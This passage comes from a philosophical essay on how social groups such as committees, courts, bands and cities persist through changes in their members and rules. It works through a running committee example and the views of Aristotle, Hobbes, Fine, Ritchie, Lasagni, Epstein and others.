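Causal succession is more promising. On this proposal, later members hold their places and act as they do because of what earlier members did. For example, Ana might have trained Dev, and Cho might have left good minutes. Nobody has to serve in both years, because three members who resign together can still hand over the keys, the accounts and a list of promises.

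The difficulty is that causes also spread outside the committee. If Ana leaves to start a rival fund and runs it the same way, its members also owe their places and habits to her. We could count only causes that run through the committee's own posts, but then we would already need some idea of what makes them posts of the same committee. The accident raises the same question. If the new members find the minutes in a drawer and carry on, the old members are causally connected to them, but through the minutes, a charter and the town's voters.

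Appointment is a more definite link between earlier and later members. By this standard, existing members must appoint each newcomer. That suits a club whose members choose their own successors, and it allows the whole membership to change in a day. But it excludes many groups. The President nominates justices of the United States Supreme Court and the Senate confirms them, so by this standard the court would not outlast its first members. Appointment can also link two different groups. If a committee made up of Ana, Ben and Cho appoints three trustees to a scholarship fund, the trustees do not become the committee.

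We could widen the proposal to cover appointment by anyone with the authority to fill the posts, so that the elected replacements count even after the accident. But new members would then be linked to old ones only through the rules that create the posts and determine who may fill them. We also end up relying on these rules if we adopt Uzquiano's idea that a group at any time is some individuals who together meet a condition. If the condition is holding a post under the town's charter, listing who meets it each year gives C and none of the other 16,777,215 sequences.

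So we can use a theory of this kind to say what sort of thing the committee is, given the facts about who belongs when. To explain why it is still the same committee, we have to look at what determines those facts, which for a committee is mostly its posts and rules. Humanity is different because newborns join it without being appointed. Overlap and causal succession both link each year's human beings to the next year's, and overlap would do so whatever the newcomers were, even if they were AI systems.

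### Members the committee might have had

Suppose that in year 2 the voters had elected Gia instead of Dev. The same committee would then have had a different member. But C could not have been different, because it contains the pair ⟨2, {Dev, Ben, Cho}⟩, and a set with Gia in Dev's place is a different set. So if the committee is C, the voters could not have elected Gia to that committee. They could only have given the town a different one. The same is true if the committee is a sum of stages and sums have their parts essentially.

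Effingham meets this objection by adding possible worlds. His full theory pairs each world with a set of the kind we have been using:

{⟨w₁, {…, ⟨2, {Dev, Ben, Cho}⟩, …}⟩, ⟨w₂, {…, ⟨2, {Gia, Ben, Cho}⟩, …}⟩, …}

If w₁ is the actual world, Dev is the actual member and Gia is a member the committee could have had. Costigan represents the Supreme Court this way, with Neil Gorsuch on the court in one world and Merrick Garland in his seat in another. The fusions in Wilhelm's 2020 theory also include stages from other worlds, and Costigan compares these fusions to five-dimensional objects.

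Adding worlds also helps with groups that share all their members. A swimming team and a water polo team might have exactly the same members for as long as they exist. They would be one set if only times were included, but including worlds makes them two, provided that someone could have joined one team without joining the other.

However, the problem of arbitrary sequences now comes back in a worse form. We need a reason to group our committee with the trio that includes Gia in w₂ rather than with some bowling team there. Causal succession and appointment cannot provide one, because nobody in one world causes anything or appoints anyone in another. Shared members might help where Ben and Cho serve in both worlds, but not where the town elected three other people from the start. A shared origin, such as being founded under the same charter, looks like a better candidate, but it is again a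 fact about more than the members.

The alternative is to keep the group in the actual world and use its counterparts in other possible worlds to explain how its membership could have differed. For Wilhelm, "the committee could have had Gia as a member" is true if and only if, in some possible world, a counterpart of the committee has Gia (or a counterpart of hers) as a member. Different names for a group can make different similarities relevant to what counts as its counterpart. In year 1, Ana, Ben and Cho are both the committee and the chess club. If Gia hates chess, it may be true that the committee could have had her as a member but false that the chess club could have.

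Saul Kripke objected to counterparts because a man who might have won an election cares about what could have happened to him, not to someone like him. The objection has less force when applied to a committee's possible members. If voters wonder whether Gia might have served, a similar committee with Gia on it seems to answer their question. The objection has more force when applied to a committee over time, because a school with a ten-year promise of money wants it from the committee that made the promise, not from a similar one.

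## Groups as structured wholes with replaceable members

Aristotle asked what makes a city the same city because people were arguing about debts. He wrote in the *Politics* (III.3) that when a democracy replaced a tyranny, some citizens refused to repay the tyrant's loans, saying that the tyrant, not the city, had borrowed the money. To assess this excuse, we need to know when a city is still the same city and when it has become a different one.

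Aristotle thought that a city remains the same chiefly when its constitution remains the same, whether its inhabitants are the same people or entirely different ones. He rejected location as the test, since someone could build a wall round the whole Peloponnese without making it one city. He also considered whether a city stays the same while people of the same stock live there, although some are always dying and others being born, just as we call a river the same although its water keeps flowing away. But a city is a partnership of citizens in a constitution, so when the constitution takes a different form, the city seems to be different too. Similarly, a tragic chorus differs from a comic one even if the same people sing in both, and the same notes make a different mode when their arrangement changes.

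Aristotle used "constitution" (*politeia*) to mean the way a city arranges its offices, especially the highest, rather than a written document. On his view, a city can survive the replacement of all its citizens if its constitution stays the same. By the same reasoning, Ana's committee is the same committee in year 4 because it has the same three posts with the same powers. His view also implies that a change of constitution ends the city, even if every citizen stays. Such a change does not automatically cancel the city's debts, because Aristotle treated whether it should still honour its agreements as a separate question.

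### Positions and their occupants

Lasagni calls the modern heirs of this view neo-Aristotelians, and counts Kit Fine, Paul Sheehy and Katherine Ritchie among them. They identify a group by its structure as well as its matter, meaning its members. According to Pagano (2023), most philosophers agree with Fine and Ritchie that a group is one thing rather than many.

Ritchie (2020) builds her theory on social structures, which are networks of relations that depend on social factors such as practices, agreements and laws. The relations connect positions, or nodes, and a node may carry restrictions on what can occupy it. For Ana's committee, the structure might look like this:

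- **Nodes:** chair, treasurer, secretary.
- **Relations:** the chair presides over the other two and signs what the secretary writes, the treasurer pays out what the chair has authorised, the secretary keeps minutes for all three, and the majority decides.
- **Node restrictions:** only an adult resident of the town may hold a post.

People jointly realise this structure when each of them occupies at least one node and no node is empty. A person occupies a node by standing in the relations it requires to whoever occupies the other nodes. One person can occupy two nodes, but many structures need at least two people because they include a relation that nobody can stand in to herself. For example, nobody can second her own motion.

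Ritchie identifies a group with a realised structure, not with the structure itself. If committees in two towns had exactly the same posts, powers and restrictions, they would share one structure but still be two groups, each with its own members.

Kathrin Koslicki has a similar theory of objects in general. As Lasagni reports it, a structure provides slots and restricts what type of object may fill each slot and how those objects must be arranged. A water molecule, for example, has slots for two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, which must bond in a particular way. In Koslicki's view, such an object differs from the sum of its parts because it can survive their replacement and because its existence depends on their arrangement.

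Ana, Ben and Cho realise the committee's structure in year 1. When Dev replaces Ana, he stands in the same relations to Ben and Cho as she did, so the structure is still realised. In her original version of the theory, Ritchie held that a group persists only if its structure is continuously realised (quoted in Fine 2020, *The Identity of Social Groups*). This condition can be met however quickly the members are replaced. If three newcomers take over at the moment all three members resign, the structure is realised throughout.

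Continuity is required because different groups can have the same structure. In year 4, the committee in the next town also realises the structure that Ana's committee had in year 1, but it is a different committee. If the town dissolves the original committee and founds another on the same model a year later, that is a different committee too. A structuralist therefore has to say what makes a later realisation of a structure a continuation of an earlier one. Ritchie suggests that causal origin plausibly matters, that the intentions of members and of outsiders with authority may also matter, and that the conditions may vary widely between types of group. Lasagni calls these remarks hypotheses rather than arguments.

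These suggestions resemble the links of causal succession and appointment that a theory of successive memberships needs, but positions make the links more definite. Dev is Ana's successor because he has the post she had, whereas the scholarship trustees and the chess players have no such posts.

Vacancies are a problem if a realisation requires an occupant for every node. Taken strictly, that requirement implies that the United States Supreme Court did not exist between Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death in September 2020 and Amy Coney Barrett's arrival the following month. Ritchie can avoid this by treating "associate justice" as one node with several occupants, which seven people can fill as well as eight. That does not help when a position held by one person is vacant, as when the Chief Justice dies or Ana's committee is waiting for a new treasurer.

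Fine's more general solution is to let a node take a null value. A single-parent family can then have the same structure as a family with two parents, with one parent node empty. Similarly, a committee would keep its structure without a treasurer. Fine also lets a node take several values, as in a family with two fathers. A harder question is whether all the nodes could be empty at once, which would leave a group with no members.

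### Fine's two kinds of embodiment

Fine thinks that groups have the same general nature as material things. He believes that if we know how a material thing can change its matter over time, we also know how a committee can change its members. He recognises two ways to make one object out of others besides forming their sum.

The simpler one, which he calls rigid embodiment, combines objects into a whole in which they stand in some relation. Fine's example is a married couple, John and Mary. Their sum exists whether or not they have ever met, but the couple exists only while they are married. We can write the couple as ⟨John, Mary / married⟩. More generally, ⟨a, b, c / R⟩ exists at a time if and only if a, b and c stand in relation R at that time. Replacing any of the objects, or the relation, gives a different rigid embodiment.

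A committee involves many relations, but Fine can combine them into one. Let R hold between x, y and z if and only if x presides over y and z, x signs what z writes, y pays out what x has authorised, and so on through the list of relations above. That gives four rigid embodiments:

- e₁ = ⟨Ana, Ben, Cho / R⟩
- e₂ = ⟨Dev, Ben, Cho / R⟩
- e₃ = ⟨Dev, Eli, Cho / R⟩
- e₄ = ⟨Dev, Eli, Fay / R⟩

None of these survives the departure of a member. If the committee were e₁, it would have ended in year 2, as it would if it were a set.

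Fine therefore adds variable embodiment, which produces an object that appears as different, more particular objects at different times. He calls these its manifestations. A family is a variable embodiment because its manifestation changes whenever a child is born. A principle determines which object is the manifestation at each time, and the variable embodiment exists whenever the principle picks something out. For the committee C, with principle F, we have

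F(1) = e₁, F(2) = e₂, F(3) = e₃, F(4) = e₄

The committee, C, is a single thing that has e₁ as its manifestation in year 1 and e₄ in year 4. It was never identical with e₁, e₄ or any other year's members, even as organised in that year, so the puzzle's contradiction does not arise.

Despite the resemblance, C differs from Effingham's set of pairs because it is the embodiment of F and not the function F itself, so it can consist of people and go out of existence. C could also have had other manifestations. If F picks out whoever holds the three posts under the town's charter, standing in R, then it would have picked out ⟨Gia, Ben, Cho / R⟩ if the voters had elected Gia in year 2. The same committee would have had a different member, which the set of pairs could not allow unless it included possible worlds.

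The theory also distinguishes the committee from the chess club in year 1. The club's manifestation contains the same people, Ana, Ben and Cho, but in a different relation, so it is a different rigid embodiment.

However, a principle might also be an arbitrary list. If every principle has an embodiment, then all sixteen million sequences of members are again included, this time as variable embodiments. Fine accepts a "rich abundance" in the ways that objects can form wholes. His theory explains what it is for the committee to survive if the committee is C, but not why the town's word "committee" refers to C. To explain that, we have to look at the charter and what the town does with it.

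In Fine's theory, structure also explains how a group gets its properties from its parts. A house is red if its exterior is red, and a country declares war if its leader does. Fine insists that such statements are literally true, since for a house to be red simply is for its exterior to be red. A part's position in a structure can explain why it counts for more than other parts in these cases, which would be hard to explain if groups were mere aggregates. So the committee promised the school a grant because Ana signed the letter as chair. It made the promise in year 1 and still exists in year 4, when Dev, who signed nothing, is chair.

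### A committee that figures in its own definition

The principle for a group's manifestations may be hard to state without mentioning the group itself. Fine imagines a university department whose by-laws say that no committee may last more than a year without the department's consent. When the year is up, a majority must agree that this very committee should continue, not just that the department should have a committee of the same sort. So if we try to say what the committee is by giving the principle for its manifestations, the principle for the second year refers to the committee.

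Definitions in mathematics can contain the same kind of loop. Someone might define a set as the one whose only member is itself. Philosophers who believe that sets exist independently of us could accept this definition if such a set exists, but those who believe that we construct sets could not, because we would need to have the set already in order to construct it.

Fine suspects, but does not claim to prove, that the loop is less serious for committees. The department's members refer to the committee only in the content of an attitude, when they consent to its continuing, and an object of thought may need only a partial existence in the mind. If he is right, people's wish that *this* committee should continue can be part of what keeps it going. But we could not then use that wish to teach someone what it means for the committee to continue.

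### The fellows of All Souls in Corsica

If all the fellows of All Souls College, Oxford, went on holiday to Corsica, the college would stay on the High Street, and no part of it would be in Corsica. This is awkward for Fine, because his general rules place a rigid embodiment where its component objects are, and a variable embodiment where its current manifestation is. If the fellows help to compose the college, it should be in Corsica with them.

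Fine's solution is that objects enter a whole with a certain status. An object can be a spatial part, which helps determine where the whole is, or a merely temporal part, whose location doesn't affect the location of the whole. (Perdurance theories use "temporal part" differently, to mean a stage in a thing's career.) All Souls has its building as a spatial part and its fellows as temporal parts at most. Fine compares a set of two politicians, which on his view has both of them as parts but has no location.

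Whether a group is located where its members are depends on the kind of group. A team is in Corsica if its players are. An academic department might be where its people are or where its building is, and Fine allows that an organisation like the Red Cross may not be anywhere. He rejects Ruben's assumption that a whole must be where its parts are, so he can count the fellows as parts of a college without placing the college at the beach when they are there. Hawley would locate the college where its fellows are and treat its address as a legal fact. Fine objects that this loses the intuition that a group is often not where its members are.

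Fine's answer fits our judgements better than Hawley's, but we can't use it to predict them, because to find out whether the fellows are spatial parts, we have to ask where we would say the college is. The distinction still matters for persistence, because it allows for parts that are not members. After every fellow has been replaced, the college still has its building, so not all of its parts have been replaced. Ana's committee, which meets in whatever room is free, has no such lasting part.

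### The court and its justices

Some philosophers agree that a group is distinct from its members but say less about what it is. They hold that the members constitute the group, as bronze constitutes a statue without being identical with it. (This has nothing to do with constitutions in Aristotle's sense.)

Uzquiano's puzzle about the Supreme Court is the best-known argument for this view of groups. As López de Sa quotes him, Uzquiano observed that the court's members are exactly the serving justices, that it is located where they are, and that it seems to meet whenever enough of them meet under the official rules. But the court can change its justices, and it can share them all with an ethics committee. He therefore concluded that the court is a group, rather than the set or plurality of its justices, and that the justices somehow compose it while they serve and other people can compose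 it later.

Uzquiano anticipated the kind of reply that Hawley gives for the two transport boards. According to that reply, when the justices hear a case, they are in session *as the Supreme Court* but not as the ethics committee. Uzquiano answered that if the two bodies are identical, the ethics committee is in session as the Supreme Court, which no ethics committee has the power to do.

López de Sa thinks it is debatable whether that last claim is literally false or only misleading. His parallel case of a Chief Justice who also heads the ethics committee applies here too, since the head of that committee would then chair hearings "as the Chief Justice". If Uzquiano's reasoning shows that the court is more than its members, then it also shows that the Chief Justice is more than the person in the post. The Chief Justice would be what Alan Sidelle calls an "office" person, composed of different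 human beings at different times.

Few people believe in office persons, so this counts against the constitution view. Fine's theory seems to readily allow such an object, a variable embodiment whose manifestations are the successive Chief Justices. A defender of Fine can admit that this object exists but deny that "the Chief Justice" refers to it, since we say that a Chief Justice was born and went to school. But the defender is then using how we speak to decide what our words refer to, and so cannot object in principle when López de Sa does the same for "the Supreme Court".

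The constitution view and Fine's theory both allow the court to outlast its justices, but Fine's theory explains more. Saying only that nine people constitute both a court and an ethics committee does not explain what makes these two different things. Fine can point to the different relations in which the same people stand. He also includes the relation in his account of what the court is, and counts the justices among its components. Fine complains that Hindriks, who also treats groups as constituted by people, does not explain in his account of constitution how members could compose a group.

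A defender of constitution can add the missing explanation by appealing to the rules under which each body works. That would bring the view close to Fine's, but without his general theory of embodiments and the extra objects that may come with it. Uzquiano has since come to hold instead that a group is nothing over and above the members who meet its condition.

### Bands that need their singer

Structuralist accounts allow groups to change their members easily, perhaps too easily in some cases. Lasagni discusses the band Florence and the Machine, whose singer, Florence Welch, has been a member since it formed in 2007. Other musicians have come and gone, and when the drummer Christopher Hayden left in 2018, fans still regarded it as the same band. But Lasagni thinks that if Welch had left instead, a fan could reasonably have said it was no longer the same band.

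Ritchie's theory can account for this through node restrictions, which limit who can occupy a position in the structure. A restriction normally specifies a kind of occupant, such as a judge or an adult. Ritchie says that, as a limiting case, a node might require one particular person, and she mentions bands as a possible example. If the vocalist's node is restricted to Welch, the structure cannot be realised without her. The drummer's node has no such restriction, so Hayden could be replaced. The theory can therefore explain the difference between them and still hold that groups persist through their structures.

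Lasagni suggests that the same may hold for the Beatles and, "perhaps", for the Italian party Forza Italia and its leader Silvio Berlusconi. Berlusconi died in 2023, and the party continued under Antonio Tajani. A structuralist could say that the node was never restricted to Berlusconi, who had merely dominated the party; that the restriction was real, and the present party is a new one with the old name; or that the party changed the restriction, and so survived a change of structure.

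After someone leaves a group, we can say there was a node restriction if the group seems to have ended, and deny it if the group seems to have survived. Node restrictions therefore explain whether a group survives only if we can identify them without first deciding whether it did. Lasagni looks for them in the social factors on which the structure depends, such as an agreement between the members or a record contract. A contract that names Welch as the singer would be independent evidence of a restriction. Fans' disappointment at her departure would be much weaker evidence, since they might be disappointed to lose any singer they liked.

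Lasagni also takes cases like this to show that keeping the same structure is not sufficient for persistence, but that does not quite follow. If the restriction to Welch is part of the structure, a band with another singer lacks the original structure, so it is not a different group with the same structure. Lasagni replies that people who fail to meet a structure's membership conditions might still realise it at a later time. This is hard to reconcile with her explanation that different people can realise a structure insofar as they meet the requirements of its nodes. The committee in the next town is a clearer example of a different group with the same structure.

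If even one position, or node, in a group's structure can be filled only by a particular named person, the group cannot survive the replacement of all its members, however slowly it happens. A node restricted to a kind of occupant can be refilled any number of times by others of that kind. If the node is reserved for human beings, the restriction could exclude an AI system.

### Committees that change their rules

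David Hume, unlike Aristotle, thought a republic could change its constitution and remain the same republic. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1.4.6), he compared the soul to a republic whose members are linked by ties of government and subordination and give rise to others who carry it on. He thought causation connected the republic's parts through changes in its members, laws and constitution. But he also thought the identity we ascribe to such changing things is, strictly speaking, a fiction, so his remark is better evidence of how people judge whether a republic is still the same one than of what republics are.

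People treat a country as the same one after its constitution changes. France was a founding member of the United Nations in 1945, and it did not have to reapply after adopting new constitutions in 1946 and 1958. Fine argues from similar cases that a group need not keep its structure. A company can absorb other companies and shed departments, and a country can transform its system of government in a revolution. He also imagines a society, the Inconstants, whose policy is to change its structure radically every year. Their existence as that group depends on continuing to make these changes.

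Variable embodiment can accommodate changes in a group's structure as well as its members. If the committee C moves from majority to unanimous voting in year 5, a slightly different relation R′ replaces R, and the new manifestation is ⟨Dev, Eli, Fay / R′⟩. C persists if its principle picks out this object for year 5. Fine holds that any constraints on the structure of a group's manifestations are essential to the group. For example, a family must always consist of parents and their children. But he gives no general way to identify a particular group's constraints.

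Other structuralists address more directly how much a group's structure can change while the group survives. Sheehy holds that a group survives when its parts "continue to be organized in the relevant object-making fashion". Lasagni asks how much that organisation can vary. Ritchie now says that groups can persist through changes in structure, but she does not explain which changes. Hanschmann argues that three leading accounts of organised groups fail for a group that changes its members, changes the functional relations between them, and eventually ceases to exist.

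Lasagni's proposal begins with what a structure depends on. For Ritchie, a structure depends constitutively on social factors if we have to mention them in defining it, if it could not exist without them, or if they ground its existence. Lasagni concentrates on grounding, in which some facts make another fact hold without causing it. A charter may ground the fact that the committee has a chair, a treasurer and a secretary. It may also leave some matters open, and Lasagni suggests that a group can survive changes of structure within the limits set by its grounds.

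Her main example is a committee that chooses the winner of a competition. Whether the committee can survive a change in its procedures depends on what grounds its structure.

| What grounds the structure | The change | Does the committee survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A charter that rules out unanimous voting | From majority to unanimous voting | No |
| A charter that allows either method | From majority to unanimous voting | Yes |
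| A charter that lets the members choose a method | From majority to unanimous voting | Yes |
| A charter that does not mention a spokesperson | The members elect one | Yes, if no other ground excludes it |
| A charter that sets the voting method, and an outside authority that makes all appointments | The members elect a spokesperson | Presumably not |

This is an attractive way to explain why a committee can change its procedures and still exist, and it allows for differences between groups. Lasagni thinks that persistence conditions are partly specific to each group, so we may have to read a group's rules to discover them. For instance, graduation committees at Italian universities might all have the same national by-laws, while each university adds its own regulations.

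Lasagni's account is harder to accept when the charter rules out unanimity. Suppose Dev, Eli and Fay ignore their charter and start to require unanimous votes. On her account, they are no longer the committee that voted by majority. Yet it would be natural to complain that the committee is breaking its own charter, which makes sense only if the committee still exists. Lasagni herself says that the change would probably bring sanctions. If a new committee has replaced the old one, it isn't clear who, apart from the three individuals, has broken the old committee's rules.

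A structuralist could avoid this result by distinguishing the structure that the charter sets up from how the members behave. The committee would then still have its majority rule, and the three members would be failing to follow it. But in that case the structure has not changed, so the example no longer shows that a forbidden change of structure ends a group. Showing that would require a case where the members succeed in replacing the structure against the rules, as revolutionaries sometimes do. Aristotle would say that such a revolution ends the city, while Hume would say that the same republic continues. Lasagni's limits support Aristotle's view, at least where nothing in the grounds allows for a revolution.

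Her treatment of the Italian parliament raises a further difficulty. She says the parliament survived the cut in its seats because the cut and the procedure behind it were compatible with the Constitution. But she also notes that the constitutional law of October 2020 amended articles 56, 57 and 59. Articles 56 and 57 had fixed the numbers of deputies and elected senators. So the Italians changed the constitutional limits on the parliament along with the parliament itself, using a procedure that the Constitution provided.

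Lasagni recognises that a group's grounds can change, and leaves open what happens to the group when they do. She calls this the transformation problem. When the change follows a recognised procedure, such as members amending a company's statute by unanimous decision, she suggests that the company persists if the amendment respects whatever gives the statute its authority. Epstein would call that source of authority an anchor of the structure. But an anchor can change too, which again raises the question of what happens to the group.

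Slow changes that follow no procedure are harder to account for. A couple may separate but stay legally married, which changes the practices that helped ground the family's structure without changing its legal status. Lasagni doubts that any code could capture how such relationships develop.

She also leaves open how to tell which social factors ground a given structure, a question she calls the identification problem. Charters and contracts are explicit, but unwritten habits and beliefs may ground a structure too, and a single structure may have many grounds. A band's structure might depend partly on its record contract and partly on the feelings and behaviour of the fans who buy its music.

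The two problems can arise together. Suppose the committee's charter says nothing about voting, and its members have always followed the majority out of habit. Over ten years they become reluctant to outvote one another, until nobody remembers a decision that was not unanimous. If the old habit was one of the grounds of the structure, unanimous voting conflicts with that structure. If it was only something the members happened to do, the charter leaves them free to vote as they like. On Lasagni's proposal, whether the committee has survived depends on which description is right, and she has not yet given a way to tell which is.

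## Groups as products of roles, rules and recognition

There are many sums, sequences and embodiments, and in each case the town's charter and practices had to determine which one was the committee. Some philosophers therefore start with the charter. They hold that a group lasts as long as the norms, offices or founding acts that establish it stay in force, whoever its members are.

### Hobbes on the city and the ship

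Thomas Hobbes (1655) gave an early version of this view in *De Corpore* (II.11.7), while discussing the ship of Theseus. He considered three tests of whether a thing is still the same. If the test were sameness of matter, the man who is punished would not be the man who sinned, since bodies are always changing. The city that repeals a law would also not be the city that made it, which Hobbes thought would confuse all civil rights. If the test were sameness of form, and someone kept the ship's old planks as repairers removed them and later put them together in the same order, both the repaired ship and the rebuilt one would be the original, which is absurd. The third test requires every property to stay the same, so a man who sat down would become someone else.

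Hobbes concluded that whether something stays the same depends on what we call it. Socrates in old age is the same man as he was in infancy, but not the same body. We call something "water" because of its matter alone, so the water in a cloud is the same water that was in the sea. Other names refer to a form that is a "beginning of motion", or source of activity. A river is the same river as long as it flows from the same fountain, even if something other than water comes to flow from it. A city is the same city as long as its acts "proceed continually from the same institution", whether or not the men are the same.

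Hobbes thought that a city survives the replacement of all its inhabitants, but that a ship with no original planks left is numerically a different ship, because a ship is matter with a certain shape. Alfenus, by contrast, had treated ships and peoples alike.

Hobbes may have used "institution" to mean a founding act. In *Leviathan* (1651), people institute a commonwealth by covenanting with one another to accept a sovereign. He argued that they also need a right of succession, an "artificial eternity of life" that lets the commonwealth survive the deaths of its rulers.

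On this reading, Hobbes's test differs from Aristotle's, which depends on the arrangement of offices. If the town dissolves Ana's committee and founds another with identical posts, the arrangement is the same, but Hobbes would count a new committee because it was founded separately. If the committee reorganises its posts by a procedure in its charter, the arrangement changes, but Hobbes would count the same committee because its acts still proceed from the original founding. Hobbes's test gives the more natural answer in both cases.

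It is incomplete, though, because many acts can be traced to a founding in some way. The same charter might set up a library board, whose acts are not the committee's. If Ana wrote to the school as a private person, her letter would not be the committee's either. To identify the committee's acts, we need to know what offices the charter creates and what their holders may do.

### Posts that carry tasks and rights

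According to Lasagni's *On What Makes a Social Group a Group Agent* (2022), Raimo Tuomela treated organised collectives as systems of tasks and rights, with fixed positions and replaceable members. As chair of her committee, Ana has the task of presiding and the right to sign letters. Her letter to the school is the committee's act if she signs it using that right. When Dev succeeds her, he acquires the same tasks and rights, however little he resembles her.

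This helps support the school's claim. If the promise in year 1 made it the treasurer's duty to pay the school every year for ten years, Eli has that duty in year 4, although he promised nothing. But a series of short-lived committees could also pass on the duty, so this does not show that a single committee has lasted.

Lasagni reads Tuomela as wavering between realism and reductionism about groups. Tuomela thought we need to describe group agents to explain what people do together, but he was inclined to regard those agents as fictitious and somehow reducible to their members. On that view, calling a committee "the same committee" after its members have been replaced is a convenient way to keep track of who has inherited which tasks.

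### Grounding and anchoring

Tuomela's system of posts does not itself explain where the posts come from. Epstein's distinction between grounding and anchoring can help. Consider three facts about the committee:

- Dev won the election for chair in year 2.
- Under the charter, whoever wins the election is the chair.
- The town adopted the charter and treats it as binding.

The first fact grounds the fact that Dev is chair, because it satisfies the condition set by the second. The third fact puts that condition in place, or anchors it. Epstein distinguishes anchors from grounds. Dev had to win the election to become chair, and the town's acceptance of the charter explains why winning it makes anyone chair.

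In *Social Ontology* (2025), Epstein finds a similar separation in Samuel von Pufendorf's 1672 work on property. Pufendorf held that property arises from tacit agreement. He dealt separately with the conditions for owning things, which vary between societies. If a hunter catches an animal on someone else's land, it belongs to the hunter in some societies and to the landowner in others. A hunter can meet the local conditions without having taken part in the agreement behind them, just as Dev can become chair under a charter he did not help write.

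When the committee changes its members, the facts that ground who holds each post change, but the facts that anchor the posts need not. Even replacing every member in a day doesn't change the anchoring facts, unless the departing members' acceptance was what kept the rules in place.

The distinction does not provide a general test of whether a group persists, and Epstein would not expect one. His *What are social groups?* (2017) describes each kind of group by four profiles, only one of which concerns its anchors.

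We also have to decide whether an anchor is a past event or a continuing practice. Suppose the town stops holding elections and everybody forgets the charter, though nobody repeals it. If adopting the charter was enough to anchor the rules, they are still in place thirty years later, and perhaps the committee is too. If the rules last only while people accept them, the committee has ended, even though nobody abolished it.

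### Norms as part of the group

Passinsky (2021), in *Norm and Object*, holds that social objects are partly made up of norms. She imagines two people on a desert island, Crusoe and Cassandra, who agree that a river will be the border between their territories. The border seems to be a concrete thing that they can cross, and their agreement seems to have created it. But it is hard to see how thought and talk alone could create a concrete thing.

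Passinsky answers that the border has a material component, the river, and normative components, such as the obligation not to cross without the other person's consent. People can create obligations by agreement, so when suitable material already exists, they can create a new social object by creating the norms. These norms may be moral, legal or merely social.

On this account, the members of a committee are its matter, and its rights and duties belong to its form. The theory resembles other accounts of structured wholes, but unlike Lasagni's proposal, it easily allows a committee to survive breaking its own charter. Because the form consists of norms rather than behaviour, a committee's majority rule still applies even if its members start requiring unanimous votes.

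On Passinsky's account, a committee can acquire different people as its material components, but a married couple cannot. This may be because a marriage gives rights and duties to two particular people, while a committee's charter gives them to whoever holds a post. Whether a group can survive complete turnover may therefore depend on how its norms identify the people they apply to.

She also remarks that the border could not outlast humankind, though the river could. Presumably the border would cease to exist because nobody would be left to have the obligations. So a social object can cease to exist while all its matter remains.

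Tobias Hansson Wahlberg, whose view Passinsky discusses, thinks we can do without the extra object. When officials declare that a corporation exists, their declaration and representations of the relevant law are all that make it true to say so. Passinsky objects that this explains our statements about corporations without explaining what corporations are. Hansson Wahlberg's simpler view may be enough for the school's purposes, since a court can enforce a promise against "the committee" without deciding whether the name refers to an extra object.

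### Decisions that outlast the people who made them

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a theory of group agents in *Group Agency* (2011). According to Lasagni, the standard account holds that a group can be an agent if it is organised so that its members can form unified plans and carry them out. List and Pettit paid particular attention to how groups make decisions, because a group can reach judgements that most of its members reject.

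Suppose the committee's policy is to pay a grant if and only if the school is eligible and the fund can afford it. The members judge as follows:

| | Is the school eligible? | Can the fund afford it? | Should the committee pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cho | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority judgements are inconsistent even though each member's judgements are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent combination of individual judgements, gives all members equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way.

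The committee can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on eligibility and affordability and deriving the third answer from those two. It then decides to pay, although only Ana thinks it should. Its judgement still depends on the members' views, but also on the procedure that combines their votes.

A procedure can also make today's judgements depend on earlier ones. In a simple model, let Jₜ be the set of judgements the committee accepts in year t, Vₜ the votes its members cast that year, and F its procedure:

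Jₜ = F(Jₜ₋₁, Vₜ)

Suppose F preserves every judgement until a vote overturns it. If no vote has overturned the year 1 judgement that the committee should pay the school, that judgement is still in J₄. The committee is still committed to the grant, even if Dev, Eli and Fay all privately think it is a waste of money.

This gives a committee something like memory, which Alfenus's opponents might say persons have and courts lack. Minutes alone are not enough, since a historian can read them without being bound by them. New members must also treat the recorded judgements as the starting point for their own decisions.

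Continuity of judgement is not enough to make a group the same group over time. If the next town's committee copied the minutes and adopted every judgement in them, it would not become the committee that made the promise. To tell the two apart, we have to ask which committee's procedure originally produced the judgements, so we are again identifying a particular body by its rules and their origin.

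Lasagni also distinguishes intrinsic agency, which depends wholly on factors internal to the group, from extrinsic agency, which depends at least partly on factors outside it. Musicians who start playing together in the street need only their own intentions and coordination. A committee that awards public money also needs authority from the town. If the town withdrew that authority, Dev, Eli and Fay could still debate applications and keep consistent minutes, but they could not award the grants. An account based on decision procedures could count them as the same agent with fewer powers. For Hobbes, their identity as a group would depend on whether their acts still proceeded from the original institution.

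### Groups with no members

If rules can preserve a group while its members change, perhaps they can also preserve it when it has no members. The early United States Supreme Court seems to be an example. The Constitutional Convention outlined the court in 1787, enough states had ratified the Constitution by 1788, and it took effect on 4 March 1789. The first justice, James Wilson, was not sworn in until 5 October, and the court held its first session the following February.

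In *The Ant Trap* (2015), Epstein asks whether the US Supreme Court existed without members when the states ratified the Constitution, or when Congress passed the Judiciary Act of 1789. *There Are no Empty Groups* (Strohmaier 2019) explains why someone might think it did. The court's power to overturn lower courts' decisions does not seem to depend on its members. If it has this power even when the bench is empty, it must exist then.

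Costigan argues that organised groups can exist without members. He imagines a college basketball team whose players all graduate in the same spring. The coach stays on, recruits intend to join in the autumn, and the athletic department has as many teams as before. He contrasts this team with one that a university disbands to save money and later re-establishes. Both universities have no players for a time, but Costigan thinks that only the second team ceases to exist.

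He also describes a group that ends although all its members carry on together. An athletic director dissolves a university's water polo team, and the players form a club with the same coach and opponents.

Costigan concludes that organised groups are abstract artefacts. He relies on Amie Thomasson's distinction between two kinds of dependence. One thing depends *constantly* on another if it can exist only while the other does, as a hammer depends on its matter. It depends *historically* on another if it needs the other only to come into existence, as a child depends on its parents. The Supreme Court depends historically on its founders. It does not depend constantly on its justices, but it does depend constantly on people remembering and respecting the constitutional principles behind it. Costigan compares the Court to Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, which could survive the loss of every score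 and recording if someone remembered how to perform it.

Because Costigan thinks the court is abstract, he has to deny that it is literally in an elevator when its justices are. He compares the claim that it is to a waiter's complaint that "the ham sandwich" left without paying, which is really about a customer. In support, he says that we cannot properly describe the court in one sentence as being on the elevator and being the third branch of government. But "the committee is in the next room and has existed for four years" sounds quite normal, and it also combines the members' location with a fact about the group. Costigan's linguistic test therefore counts against his own view in at least some cases.

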